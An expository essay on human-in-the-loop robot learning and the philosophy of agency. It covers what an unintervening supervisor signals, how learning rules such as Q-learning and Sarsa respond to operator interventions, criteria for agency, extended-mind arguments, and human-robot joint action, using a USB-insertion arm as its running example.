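Learning methods differ in how they handle the steps in which nobody intervened. HG-DAgger leaves them out of the training data. Several other methods treat them as at least acceptable. For example, RLIF gives each of them the highest possible reward, and a policy trained to imitate the whole recording copies them.

How much approval silence expresses depends on how much the supervisor was watching. Suppose 20 per cent of a robot's actions are bad. While watching, the supervisor interrupts 95 per cent of the bad actions and 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. While looking elsewhere, they interrupt nothing. If $w$ is the share of steps they watch, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an uninterrupted action was bad:

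$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2\,(1 - 0.95w)}{0.2\,(1 - 0.95w) + 0.8\,(1 - 0.05w)}$$

| Share of steps watched | Chance that an uninterrupted action was bad |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 11.9% |
| 10% (one person, ten robots) | 18.5% |
| 0% | 20% |

When a supervisor doesn't take over, that is strong evidence that the robot's action was acceptable if the supervisor is attentive, but very weak evidence if they are watching ten robots at once. In this model, an interrupted action has about an 83 per cent chance of being bad however little the supervisor watches, because supervisors only interrupt what they see. A program that learns from a busy supervisor should therefore give takeovers the same weight as it would with an attentive one, and give much less weight to actions that weren't interrupted.

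Even when operators watch every step, their not intervening does not necessarily mean they approve of what the robot is doing. Operators who leave the robot to explore between corrections, as Luo, Xu and colleagues advise, will let it take actions they think are poor. The people in the *Q-OIL* experiments tended to step in only after progress stalled, not at the original mistake. Others may leave a clumsy grip alone because they judge that taking over would disturb the task more.

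These errors harm imitation-learning programs most, and they probably explain why Ai and colleagues' strawberry-picking policy got so much worse when it also copied the robot's own actions. One remedy would be to record when the supervisor was looking and treat the other steps as unlabelled. The steps just after a takeover ends are probably the safest to treat as approved, since the supervisor has just been operating the robot.

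### The policy as written and the action carried out

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a formal description of the gap between what a policy chooses and what happens. The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, rewards, a discount and a rule for how each action changes the state. They add a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that action $a$ actually takes place in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the behaviour that takes place the empirical policy:

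$$\dot{\pi}(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

If nobody interferes, $\dot{\pi}$ and $\pi$ are the same. If an operator always backs the arm off when the connector jams, then $P_A$ gives "back off" a probability of 1 in that state, whatever the policy would have done.

The attentive supervisor and the empty chair have functions $P_A$ that differ only in states such as a jam. If the connector never jams, the two produce identical recordings, so the supervisor's unused readiness to take over cannot influence what a program learns from the recordings alone.

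Once the operator steps in, the choice of learning rule matters. Many rules use a target like that of HIL-SERL's critic, $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, but differ in which action they use for $a'$ in the next state $s'$. Q-learning uses the action with the highest current estimate. Sarsa uses the policy's next action, which becomes ambiguous when an operator can replace it. Langlois and Everitt therefore define two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen, and empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place. Evolution strategies try variants of a policy and favour those that collect more reward, without using such estimates.

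### A short route past an edge

Suppose a wheeled robot gets 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A long route takes 8 steps and is worth $10 - 8 = 2$. A short route takes 4 steps but passes an edge halfway along. If the policy steers past the edge alone, the robot falls with probability 0.3, and an attempt that ends in a fall scores −50 in total. If an operator always steers at the edge, the robot passes it safely.

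With the operator, the short route is worth $10 - 4 = 6$. Without the operator, it is worth

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times (-50) = -10.8$$

The learning rules diverge at the step that brings the robot to the edge. Two steps remain from there, so a safe crossing is worth $10 - 2 = 8$. Crossing alone is worth $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times (-48) = -8.8$, because a robot that falls has lost two of its 50 points before reaching the edge. If we ignore the discount, the target for the step onto the edge is $-1 + 8 = 7$ under empirical Sarsa and $-1 - 8.8 = -9.8$ under Q-learning and virtual Sarsa.

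| Learning rule | What it assumes happens at the edge | Value of short route | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The policy's best move | −10.8 | Long |
| Virtual Sarsa | The move the policy would choose | −10.8 | Long |
| Empirical Sarsa | The operator's steering | 6 | Short |
| Evolution strategies | Whatever produced the total reward | 6 | Short |

The −10.8 depends on two assumptions. First, the policy can't perform the operator's steering move on its own, perhaps because its commands are too coarse. If it could, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would learn the move from the operator's recorded steps, and the short route would be worth 6 to the policy acting alone. Second, the policy sometimes gets to try its own move at the edge. If the operator steers every time, the program has no data on what would happen without the steering, and its estimate could be anything. The operator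 could supply that data by holding back in one crossing out of 100, which would lower the short route's average from 6 to 5.83 and change none of the choices in the table.

Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies both learn the short route, but they differ in what they learn at the edge. Langlois and Everitt show that empirical Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for changes to the current action. It therefore still learns which of the policy's own moves is least likely to end in a fall, as long as the robot tries them. Evolution strategies account for every intervention. If the operator always steers at the edge, the policy's choice there never affects the total reward, so training does not favor better choices.

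The experiments fit this division. In one grid world, the learner could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to head for the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to avoid it. A learning rule that ignores an operator's help will also ignore damage that changes the robot's actions.

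An earlier study by Leike and colleagues suggested that the difference depends on whether a rule learns about the policy it is currently running, as Sarsa does and Q-learning doesn't. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its current policy and still ignores interventions. HIL-SERL's critic also takes its next action from the current policy, so in principle it should behave like virtual Sarsa. But the proofs assume that the agent learns with a table of values and tries every action in every state infinitely often, and a neural network trained for two hours on a real arm may behave differently. Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution when the intervention depends on what the policy tends to do.

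Frankfurt's 1969 reasoning also applies to this example. With Q-learning, the robot takes the long route whether or not an operator is waiting at the edge, so the operator has no more influence on the choice than Black has on Jones. With empirical Sarsa, the robot turns towards the edge because the operator has steered there before. The operator isn't touching the controls when the robot makes that turn, but a full explanation of it has to include the help the operator gave in training, though not the operator's readiness to help today.

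Relying on the operator isn't a mistake if the operator is reliable. A robot that always has help at the edge loses 4 points per trip by going the long way round, which is a waste unless each rescue takes operator time worth more than 4 points. If the operator steers in only a fraction $p$ of crossings, the short route is worth $6p - 10.8(1 - p)$, which beats the long route when $p$ is above about 0.76. An attentive operator could manage that with one robot. But if the operator supervises ten robots, and each is independently at an edge 5 per cent of the time, the chance that the other nine are all elsewhere when one reaches an edge is $0.95^9$, or 63 per cent. If the operator can help only in those cases, the short route is worth about −0.2. Empirical Sarsa would then learn the long route too, provided the operator was already this busy during training.

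## What a system needs to count as one agent

A robot trained by empirical Sarsa takes the short route past the edge because an operator has steered there before. The operator therefore helps explain what the robot did, but that isn't enough to make the operator part of the agent, just as a road helps explain where a car goes without being part of the driver. To decide whether the operator is part of the agent that acted, we need conditions for being an agent.

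Reinforcement learning doesn't supply criteria for counting a system as one agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed model of an agent. In the usual diagram, an agent sends actions to an environment and gets observations back. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. When an operator controls a robot arm with a 3D mouse, either the operator or the policy can correctly be described as the agent. The operator sends commands to the arm and sees the connector move, so the arm belongs to the operator's environment. The policy also sees the results of the operator's commands, so the operator belongs to the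 policy's environment.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared many definitions and found a common core: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in a particular environment. They turned this into three conditions.

*Individuality* means that the system is distinct from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but nothing in these objects holds the group together. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent has to define itself as an individual. But the regress shows only that some individuals must define themselves. A person who does so could still mark off a robot. The robot would then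 have what the philosopher Hans Jonas called an accorded identity, which people give to an artefact, unlike the identity a living thing has of its own.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its activity. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still flying somewhere. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either, because a diver and someone who slips off the same cliff fall in nearly the same way. What the diver did was to change the conditions of the fall by jumping. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

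$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

where $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they interact, and $p$ is the part of $Q$ that the system can change during a period $T$. The first two equations are symmetrical: the arm pushes on the port and the port pushes back. The third has no counterpart for the environment. When the gripper opens, it changes how the arm and the connector will interact from then on, and the port can do nothing similar. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers often have to choose which factors to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

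*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a standard it can fail to meet. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm, so they aren't actions. The norm must also be the system's own, not an observer's.

All three conditions are necessary. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth meets a norm of its own body, but the mother is the source of the activity. A bacterium that swims towards sugar satisfies all three conditions.

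### The demanding reading

Barandiaran and colleagues intend a stricter test than this, so a well-built robot that seems to pass may not qualify as an agent. They define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, keeps at least one other going, and would run down outside the network. The network's norms are whatever it needs to continue. To be an agent, the network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. The bacterium does this, because sugar feeds the reactions that rebuild the cell.

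Barandiaran and colleagues count all living systems as agents, but they don't require life, since the network could also consist of habits or patterns of brain activity that sustain one another. They exclude systems that only satisfy standards set from outside, such as those that optimise an externally fixed function. HIL-SERL's policy is excluded by this criterion because its reward comes from a classifier that learned from a person's button presses.

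The best reason to be this strict is that otherwise failure matters only to someone else. When the connector jams, the operator loses time, but the frozen policy is unaffected because its weights stay the same however the attempt ends. A habit, by contrast, tends to fade without practice. An opponent could reply that where a norm comes from matters less than whether the system corrects departures from it. The USB policy does this when it lets go of a badly held connector and picks it up again.

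*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the same conditions to large language models and concludes that they lack individuality and norms of their own, and are only partly the source of what they do. It calls them automatic because they run without human help, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that define their own identity and norms. By these definitions, the USB policy's 100 per cent "autonomous success rate" would be called automatic, since it measures how often the policy succeeds without human help.

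### Action as the work of intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the standard theory of action, which Frankfurt argued against, to Donald Davidson. Under this theory, an agent must instead have desires, beliefs and intentions that cause its movements in the right way. The bacterium probably fails this test, since it seems to have no such states. Defenders can say the theory covers intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds.

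Full teleoperation is an easy case. The operator intends to plug in the cable and this intention guides the arm, so the operator is the agent and the arm is a tool.

In a takeover, the same push on the mouse can free the connector, label a situation for the policy and change the policy's weights. Someone who turns on a light may also alert a burglar without meaning to. On the standard view, alerting the burglar is still something they did, because their action was intentional under the description "turning on the light". Similarly, an operator who means only to free the connector also teaches the policy whatever the correction contains, including any bad angle.

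Blended control raises the question of what counts as causing a movement "in the right way". In a well-known example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention led to the death he wanted, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. Suppose an operator wants the left port and nudges the connector left to avoid a capacitor. The program misreads the nudge as a choice of port and takes the connector to the left one, so the operator gets the intended result by luck. If the program had read the input correctly, the insertion would much more plausibly count as the operator's own action, even if the machine supplied most of the motion. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the right kind of causation, but the problem remains serious for the theory.

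When the frozen policy runs alone, no operator's intention guides the arm, so inserting the cable is an intentional action only if the robot has intentions. Davidson thought that intentions require language, which would rule the robot out. Instrumentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, allow us to attribute intentions to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Realists also require the system to have internal states that represent the right things. The robot could therefore count as an agent for an instrumentalist but not under the minimal account, which a bacterium satisfies.

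### The three candidates in four situations

The table uses loose versions of the three conditions. A boundary counts even if engineers drew it, and a norm counts even if training or an operator supplied it, so most of the differences in the table depend on where the activity comes from.

| Situation | Policy | Robot | Coupled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | No. It sends no commands. | No. It moves, but the operator decides how. | Doubtful. The policy contributes nothing, so this is an operator using an arm. |
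| Takeovers during learning | Only between takeovers. | Only between takeovers. | Yes, over a whole attempt. It includes whichever part is in control. |
| Blended control | Doubtful. Its command reaches the motors mixed with another. | Doubtful. Part of each command comes from outside. | Yes. It contains both sources of the movement. |
| Frozen policy alone | Doubtful. It needs an arm to change anything. | Yes. It senses, moves and corrects drift. | No. There is no operator to couple with. |

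Individuality counts against the policy in every row. Engineers can copy the same weights onto ten arms. If nine arms insert their connectors and the tenth jams, a policy that was a single agent would have succeeded and failed at once. Counting each running copy separately really makes the robot the candidate, because each copy comes with its own arm. *Transforming Agency* finds a similar difficulty with language models, where the system could be the text as it passes through the network, the network's operations or the hardware.

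The robot has a clearer boundary than the coupled system of robot and operator, because its parts are physically joined while the coupled system is connected only by an exchange of signals. The robot also has a norm, since its frozen policy steers it back towards the port because training favoured attempts that ended there. During takeovers and blending, the operator adds a second norm, which can conflict with the policy's. When they conflict, the coupled system has no single norm unless one reliably overrides the other.

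On the demanding reading, neither the policy nor the robot qualifies in any of the four situations, because neither has to act to keep itself in existence. The arm stays intact when switched off, and stored weights don't degrade. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the system as a whole must do the adjusting, and that a subsystem working to a fixed norm acts as an external constraint. A frozen policy would then be more like a constraint on the robot than part of an agent.

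The learning loop is a better candidate for a single agent. The operator's corrections depend on the policy's mistakes, and many of the policy's improvements depend on the corrections. But good corrections make further corrections unnecessary. In Luo and colleagues' training runs, the intervention rate fell to zero, so the cycle brought itself to a stop, whereas a bacterium that finds sugar keeps its own processes going. A company that earned enough from plugging in cables to pay its operators and its electricity bill would be closer to a self-maintaining network, but the candidate would then be the company rather than the loop.

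In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that a system made of a person and a machine can meet the three conditions without being alive as a whole, because its living part ensures that it meets them. But if the person supplies the individuality, the activity and the norms, it is hard to see why the agent isn't just the person with a tool. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of tools open.

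### Does agency depend on a chosen frame?

The verdicts in the table changed with how strictly we read the conditions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable, because any judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on further choices, which together make up a reference frame. They argue this separately for each condition, after splitting normativity into having a goal and adapting to pursue it.

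The first question is where the agent's boundary lies. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a person's stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Likewise, a learning program's boundary could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers. For the USB arm, we could count the 3D mouse as part of the agent or leave it out.

They argue that the source of activity depends on which causes we include in our model. In a model that contains only motor commands and arm movements, the robot's controller is the source. If we add the operator's hand, the hand becomes the source during a takeover.

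Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. So some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. The frozen USB policy adapts if we count changes in its commands, since it sends different ones when the connector drifts, but not if we count only changes in its rule, which stays the same on every attempt.

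The argument about adaptation is the easiest to answer. The policy adapts its movements but not its rule for choosing them, and everyone can agree on both points once we say which kind of adaptation we mean. The argument about goals is the hardest, because watching a system never narrows its possible goals to one.

The argument about boundaries works against Abel and colleagues' condition that a system have a boundary. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues set a stronger condition, that the system produce its boundary. An observer can draw a line around a bacterium and a nearby grain of sand, but the grain doesn't depend on the bacterium's chemistry, so the two don't form the kind of network that *Defining Agency* requires. Abel and colleagues could reply that someone still has to decide which processes and timescales to examine, but those choices leave much less freedom than drawing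 a line anywhere.

That reply is not available for a robot, because a robot does not produce a boundary in the demanding sense. The case for frame-dependence is therefore strongest for the candidates in the table. But the case is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say they have no formal proof.

### The operator outside the line, then inside

One part of the argument has a mathematical basis. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that play video games and shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. The shrinking could count as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program runs the same way under both descriptions, but the optimal value function can differ.

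In Jiang's simplest example, two equally likely situations give rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner can't tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. This prediction is exactly right if we draw the boundary between agent and environment so that the two situations count as one, but it is wrong by 0.5 each time if they count as separate. The only available action has an average reward of 0.5 under either description, but a standard theorem guarantees an average of at least 0.5 under the first and only −0.5 under the second.

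The same thing happens with an operator. Suppose the connector is upside down in half of all attempts, and the operator can see this but the cameras can't detect it. The policy could turn the connector over first, but it always pushes it in as it is. The operator notices 80 per cent of the upside-down connectors in time and turns them over, so the success rate is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$.

| Position of the operator | What the agent can see | Best possible success rate | Actual success rate |
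|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the line | Camera images | 90% | 90% |
| Inside the line | Camera images and what the operator sees | 100% | 90% |

If the operator is outside the agent, their habits are a fixed part of the environment and the policy can do no better. Turning every connector over would leave the other half upside down, and the operator would again catch 80 per cent of them. If the operator is part of the agent, the agent can see which way up the connector is and could succeed every time. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under the first description and 10 percentage points short of optimal under the second. Moving a person across the agent's boundary changes more than Jiang's examples about image processing do, because it also changes which commands count as the agent's own.

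The actual success rate doesn't depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. Jiang shows that the expected total reward of any fixed policy, from the usual starting positions, is the same wherever we draw it. Counting the operator as part of the environment changes only our description of the system. If the operator left, the system itself would change, and the success rate would fall to 50 per cent.

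The line also affects what demonstrations can teach. If the policy were trained to copy this operator, its data would pair identical images with "turn" in some recordings and "push" in others, with nothing to indicate which to choose. Jiang constructs an extreme case in which an expert can distinguish two situations at the end of a task that look the same to the learner, and picks the winning action in each. The expert wins whatever it did earlier, so it has no reason to do the earlier steps well. Its demonstrations can therefore be useless to a learner whose chance of winning depends on those steps.

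### Better and worse places for the line

For a given question, one line around the agent can clearly be better than another. An engineer who wants to know whether retraining the policy would help should put the operator outside the line, and will find that it wouldn't. An engineer considering a better camera should look at the value with the operator inside to see that up to 10 points are available.

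The choice of frame still depends on the question being asked. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame but suggest predictive or explanatory power as a principle. When the frozen policy runs alone, its weights, the camera images and the robot's other readings are enough to predict its commands, so including the absent operator doesn't improve the prediction. During learning, a model of the policy alone can't predict the steps that the operator controls. Blending can make the partner even more important, as Reddy and colleagues found when they swapped copilots between simulated pilots. Prediction therefore favours treating the robot as the agent when the policy runs alone, and the coupled system as the agent during takeovers and blending. But predictive power can't be the only criterion, because knowing about a power cut also improves predictions about the arm, and nobody considers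 the power station part of the agent that plugs in cables.

Which candidate is the most stable depends on the length of time considered. All three last through a single 12-second attempt. Over a working day, the operator may hand over to a colleague, and it is unclear whether the coupled system then has a new part or has been replaced by a new system. Over a year, the arm may run many policies, while a frozen policy could outlast several arms. Longer periods therefore favour the robot or the frozen policy over the coupled system. But stability alone is not enough to make something an agent, since a rock is more stable than any of them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) therefore adds two other tests: the candidate must be able to stay within safe conditions, and its actions must make a difference to something outside it. The paper compares candidates only when choices such as the length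 of time are the same for each, so a robot's stability over a year does not count against a coupled system proposed as the agent for one attempt.

Density of interaction means how often and how strongly the parts affect one another. In an attempt with one short takeover, the operator watches throughout but affects the arm only briefly, so density favours counting the robot alone as the agent. In full teleoperation, it favours the operator and the arm together. Under blending, it favours the coupled system only while the person is steering, which was less than half the time with SAPS's equal blend on the real arm. However, density alone would make the connector part of the agent during an insertion, because the gripper interacts more closely with the connector than with the operator. The demanding definition avoids this mistake because it requires processes that keep one another going, and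 the connector doesn't need the gripper to remain a connector.

On all of these grounds, the robot counts as one agent when the frozen policy runs alone. The grounds give different answers for takeovers, where the right boundary around the agent depends on how long a period we want to explain. If a pin in the port bends at step 63 of an attempt, an investigator should check whether the policy or the operator was in control at that step. If pins bend only on Fridays, though the arm and the policy are the same all week, the investigator should look at the coupled system, starting with who works on Fridays.

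## Is the operator a part, a partner or a user?

Tracing the bent pins to the person on the Friday shift gives an investigator a reason to study the operator and the robot together, but it doesn't settle how the two are related. The operator may be part of the thing that plugs in the cable, as a hand is part of a person. They may be a partner, a separate agent who does the job with the robot. Or they may be a user, who uses the robot to do the job.

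### The notebook argument

The argument for calling the operator a part comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit a gap. Imagining a 90-degree rotation takes about a second, while rotating the shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to pick the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. If a future player had a brain implant that rotated the image equally fast, we would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking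 had it happened inside.

Clark and Chalmers then apply the idea to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory, and she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides him as her memory guides her. They conclude that Otto is "a coupling of biological organism and external resources".

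For the USB arm, the argument would go like this:

1. If the robot contained a module that noticed a crooked grip and supplied the movements to fix it, the module would be part of what controls the arm.
2. An operator with a 3D mouse does the same job from outside.
3. Being outside makes no difference by itself.
4. The operator is therefore part of what controls the arm.

Step 2 is the weak point, because whether two things do the same job depends on how much detail we include. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, warns that parity arguments either include too much or lead to an unresolved dispute over the right level of detail. If correcting a crooked plug is enough to count as doing the same job, a port with a funnel-shaped opening is also part of what controls the arm. If we include more detail, the operator no longer matches the module, since operators react slowly, get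 tired and see things that the cameras miss.

Even if the argument works, getting from control of the arm to an agent takes another step. Gertler similarly separates Clark and Chalmers' claim about processing from their more contentious claim about beliefs.

### Operator, supervisor and labeller

Clark and Chalmers count only some useful objects as part of a mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but they are unsure whether this is necessary.

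The outside resource can be another person. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell was good at remembering them and served as his memory at 36 championship tournaments. They write that a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility is what matters. Nell Wooden still had a mind of her own, so an operator could be part of an extended robot without ceasing to be an agent.

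A live operator is present for the whole attempt, and the arm carries out their commands without checking them. This resembles the way Otto automatically accepts the entries in his notebook, although he could in principle doubt one and the arm has no such ability. Access is a bigger problem for counting the operator as part of the agent. Otto opens his notebook when he needs an address, but the HIL-SERL policy can't consult the operator, who steps in unasked. In robot-gated methods, the program can request help, and an operator who answers such requests is more like the notebook than one who alone decides when to take over.

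A takeover may last only a second or two, but Clark and Chalmers think something can be part of a cognitive process even if it is connected only briefly. They imagine plugging an extra short-term memory module into the brain, and argue that the processes involving it are just as cognitive as if it had always been there. By this reasoning, the operator could be part of the control process for the twelve steps of a takeover. To be a lasting part of the robot, as Otto's notebook is of Otto, the operator would have to be reliably available.

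An occasional supervisor usually isn't part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers consider it harmless that Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but they concede that it would be a problem if the notebook were often missing when he needed it. A supervisor who watches ten robots in turn is often missing when one of them needs help, and an alarm would only partly solve this.

Someone who relabels the robot's actions afterwards doesn't meet the conditions. Clark and Chalmers require the outside resource to be active during the behaviour, not "dangling at the other end of a long causal chain". The labeller's judgement affects the policy's weights, which are active during later attempts, but that doesn't make the labeller a part of the robot, just as the friend who told Inga about the exhibition isn't a part of Inga.

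### Connected or included?

The best-known objection, from Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that two things can affect each other closely without either being part of the other. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to it but aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa joke about why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, with Clark's supposed answer being "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy.

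In their view, we need an account of what makes a process cognitive before we can ask where such processes occur. They propose that cognition must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. A warning light means "overheating" because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a tree doesn't get its meaning from agreement. They add that, as far as the evidence shows, the processes that qualify occur only in brains.

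On this proposal, the operator thinks and the policy probably doesn't, which undermines the argument for an extended robot. Otto could already think before he had a notebook. If the robot doesn't think on its own, connecting the operator to it can't make the operator part of the robot's mind.

In a passage quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark replies to the objection that it is almost unintelligible to ask whether a single part, such as a neuron or a pencil, is "cognitive". No neuron does arithmetic, but neurons are parts of something that does. This is a good answer to the joke about the pencil but not to the example of the muscle, because we still need to know which connected things make up a whole.

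Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, answers the objection by replacing cognition with control, which engineers understand better. On the account Gentry adapts, a system controls something if its behaviour comes close to its goal, across a range of circumstances, through the process that normally produces its successes. A camera's autofocus meets these conditions. It becomes part of a photographer's extended control because it processes information about the lens, the photographer expects it to deliver a sharp image, and the photographer has delegated the focusing to it.

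The frozen USB policy passes too, since it succeeded from varied starting positions. Whoever starts it expects the plug to go in and has delegated the job to the arm. Gentry's conditions therefore clearly make the robot part of the person's control, whereas we were looking for the person to be part of the robot's.

### The robot as part of the person

Clark and Chalmers also put the person at the centre and the object outside. The four-step argument about the USB arm puts the robot at the centre and the person outside, which is consistent with the parity principle. If both versions succeed, they identify the same collection of parts as one coupled system, but we still don't know whether that system is an extended robot or an extended person.

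We can sometimes use the acceptance condition to decide whether the policy is part of the operator. In the version that Adams and Aizawa quote from Clark, information from the outside resource should not usually face critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people". A supervisor watches the policy because they don't take its choices on trust, and the more closely they watch, the less the policy resembles Otto's notebook. The policy is much closer to being part of an operator who lets blended assistance finish every insertion without questioning it.

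Whether the person can be part of the robot's control may depend on how the robot learned. A robot-gated program delegates when it requests help. A robot trained by empirical Sarsa, the learning rule that relies on the operator's steering, also has something like an expectation of the operator, but one trained by virtual Sarsa has none.

Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, accepts that a device can be part of someone's thinking but argues that the person and device together are not an autonomous agent. On this view, an autonomous agent must experience itself as the cause of its actions and understand what its own mental states are about. Tomczyk borrows an argument from Chalmers that information is conscious only if it is directly available for guiding behaviour as a whole. A person has to look at a notebook before using what it contains, so consciousness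 stays inside the person, and so does autonomous agency.

Readers who think that a bacterium can act will reject the requirement of consciousness, although Tomczyk is discussing only autonomous action. The argument also covers only one person with a device that has no intentions, so it doesn't rule out agents made up of several people, and it would need extending if the robot had intentions of its own.

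Tomczyk also discusses the opposing view of Farina and Lavazza, who treat a deeply integrated device as part of the agent. They describe a necklace that makes an annoying sound when its wearer drinks alcohol. If the necklace fails and the wearer gets drunk, they think it unfair to judge the wearer as if the device had never been part of them. An operator who has learned to leave the last few millimetres to the robot's assistance would be in a similar position if it cut out. Tomczyk agrees that losing the device changes the person and that we should treat them accordingly, but replies that the human was always the one who decided what to do.

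### Acting together

If the operator is a partner, there are two agents who share an activity. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) describes what this takes for two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of the car. Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to one another along the way. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is out in the open between them.

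An operator might think "we're going to get this plug in", but the HIL-SERL policy has no plan that includes the operator, and it behaves the same way if the operator leaves. Some shared-autonomy systems come closer to partnership. For example, Nikolaidis and colleagues' bottle-clearing robot gave way if the person working with it insisted. But mutual adjustment isn't enough to make two agents partners. In an example Bratman takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other without walking together.

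The robot could still be a partner despite these failures, because Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient for acting together, not as necessary. Other conditions could also be sufficient.

Seumas Miller (2025) defines joint action more strictly in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, giving conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient. Two agents must each act intentionally for the same end, each believing that the other is doing their part, and both must know all this about each other. Two people lifting a piano onto a truck meet these conditions, but when a person and a robot do it, Miller calls the task merely analogous to joint action. He argues that robots can't choose their ultimate ends or recognise moral considerations, and that they are, or ought to be, instruments under human control. He also doubts that a human and a robot could form a single collective agent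 with its own intentions, because they are so different. He limits these conclusions to robots that already exist or soon will.

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, think that such standards are too high. Davidson argues that an agent can have a belief or desire only as part of a web of beliefs. To intend to pour coffee, for instance, it must understand pouring, liquids and much else. Strasser and Wilby answer that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint activities without such a web, and that an all-or-nothing standard makes it hard to explain how a child could become an agent. They also respond to John Searle's claim that mental states are biological, replying that things that aren't alive may be capable of agency too.

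They propose a kind of joint action in which the machine has to meet lower standards than the human. People would treat the machine as having goals, but only within the domain it was designed for. This fits the USB arm quite well. While the connector is drifting, the operator can predict what the arm will do by assuming it's trying to reach the port. Once the cable has snagged on a screw, that assumption may no longer help, and the operator has to treat the arm as a mechanism again.

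Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, classify human-machine interactions by whether the two share a goal and whether people have anticipated everything the machine might do. When they share a goal that a human set, they are collaborating if the machine follows a fully anticipated program and cooperating if it may do things that nobody anticipated. Schmidt and Loidolt call both weak partnerships and reserve strong partnership for participants who are broadly on a par, as two people are. By this scheme, an operator collaborates with a script that puts the cable back and cooperates with the learned policy that plugs it in, provided they share a goal. If the operator wants the plug in the port and the policy is only avoiding takeovers, they are merely coordinating, like drivers at a junction.

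Miller's critics mostly disagree with him about how much of human cooperation the word "joint" should require, and an experiment on the USB arm wouldn't settle that. They don't claim that robots have abilities he has overlooked.

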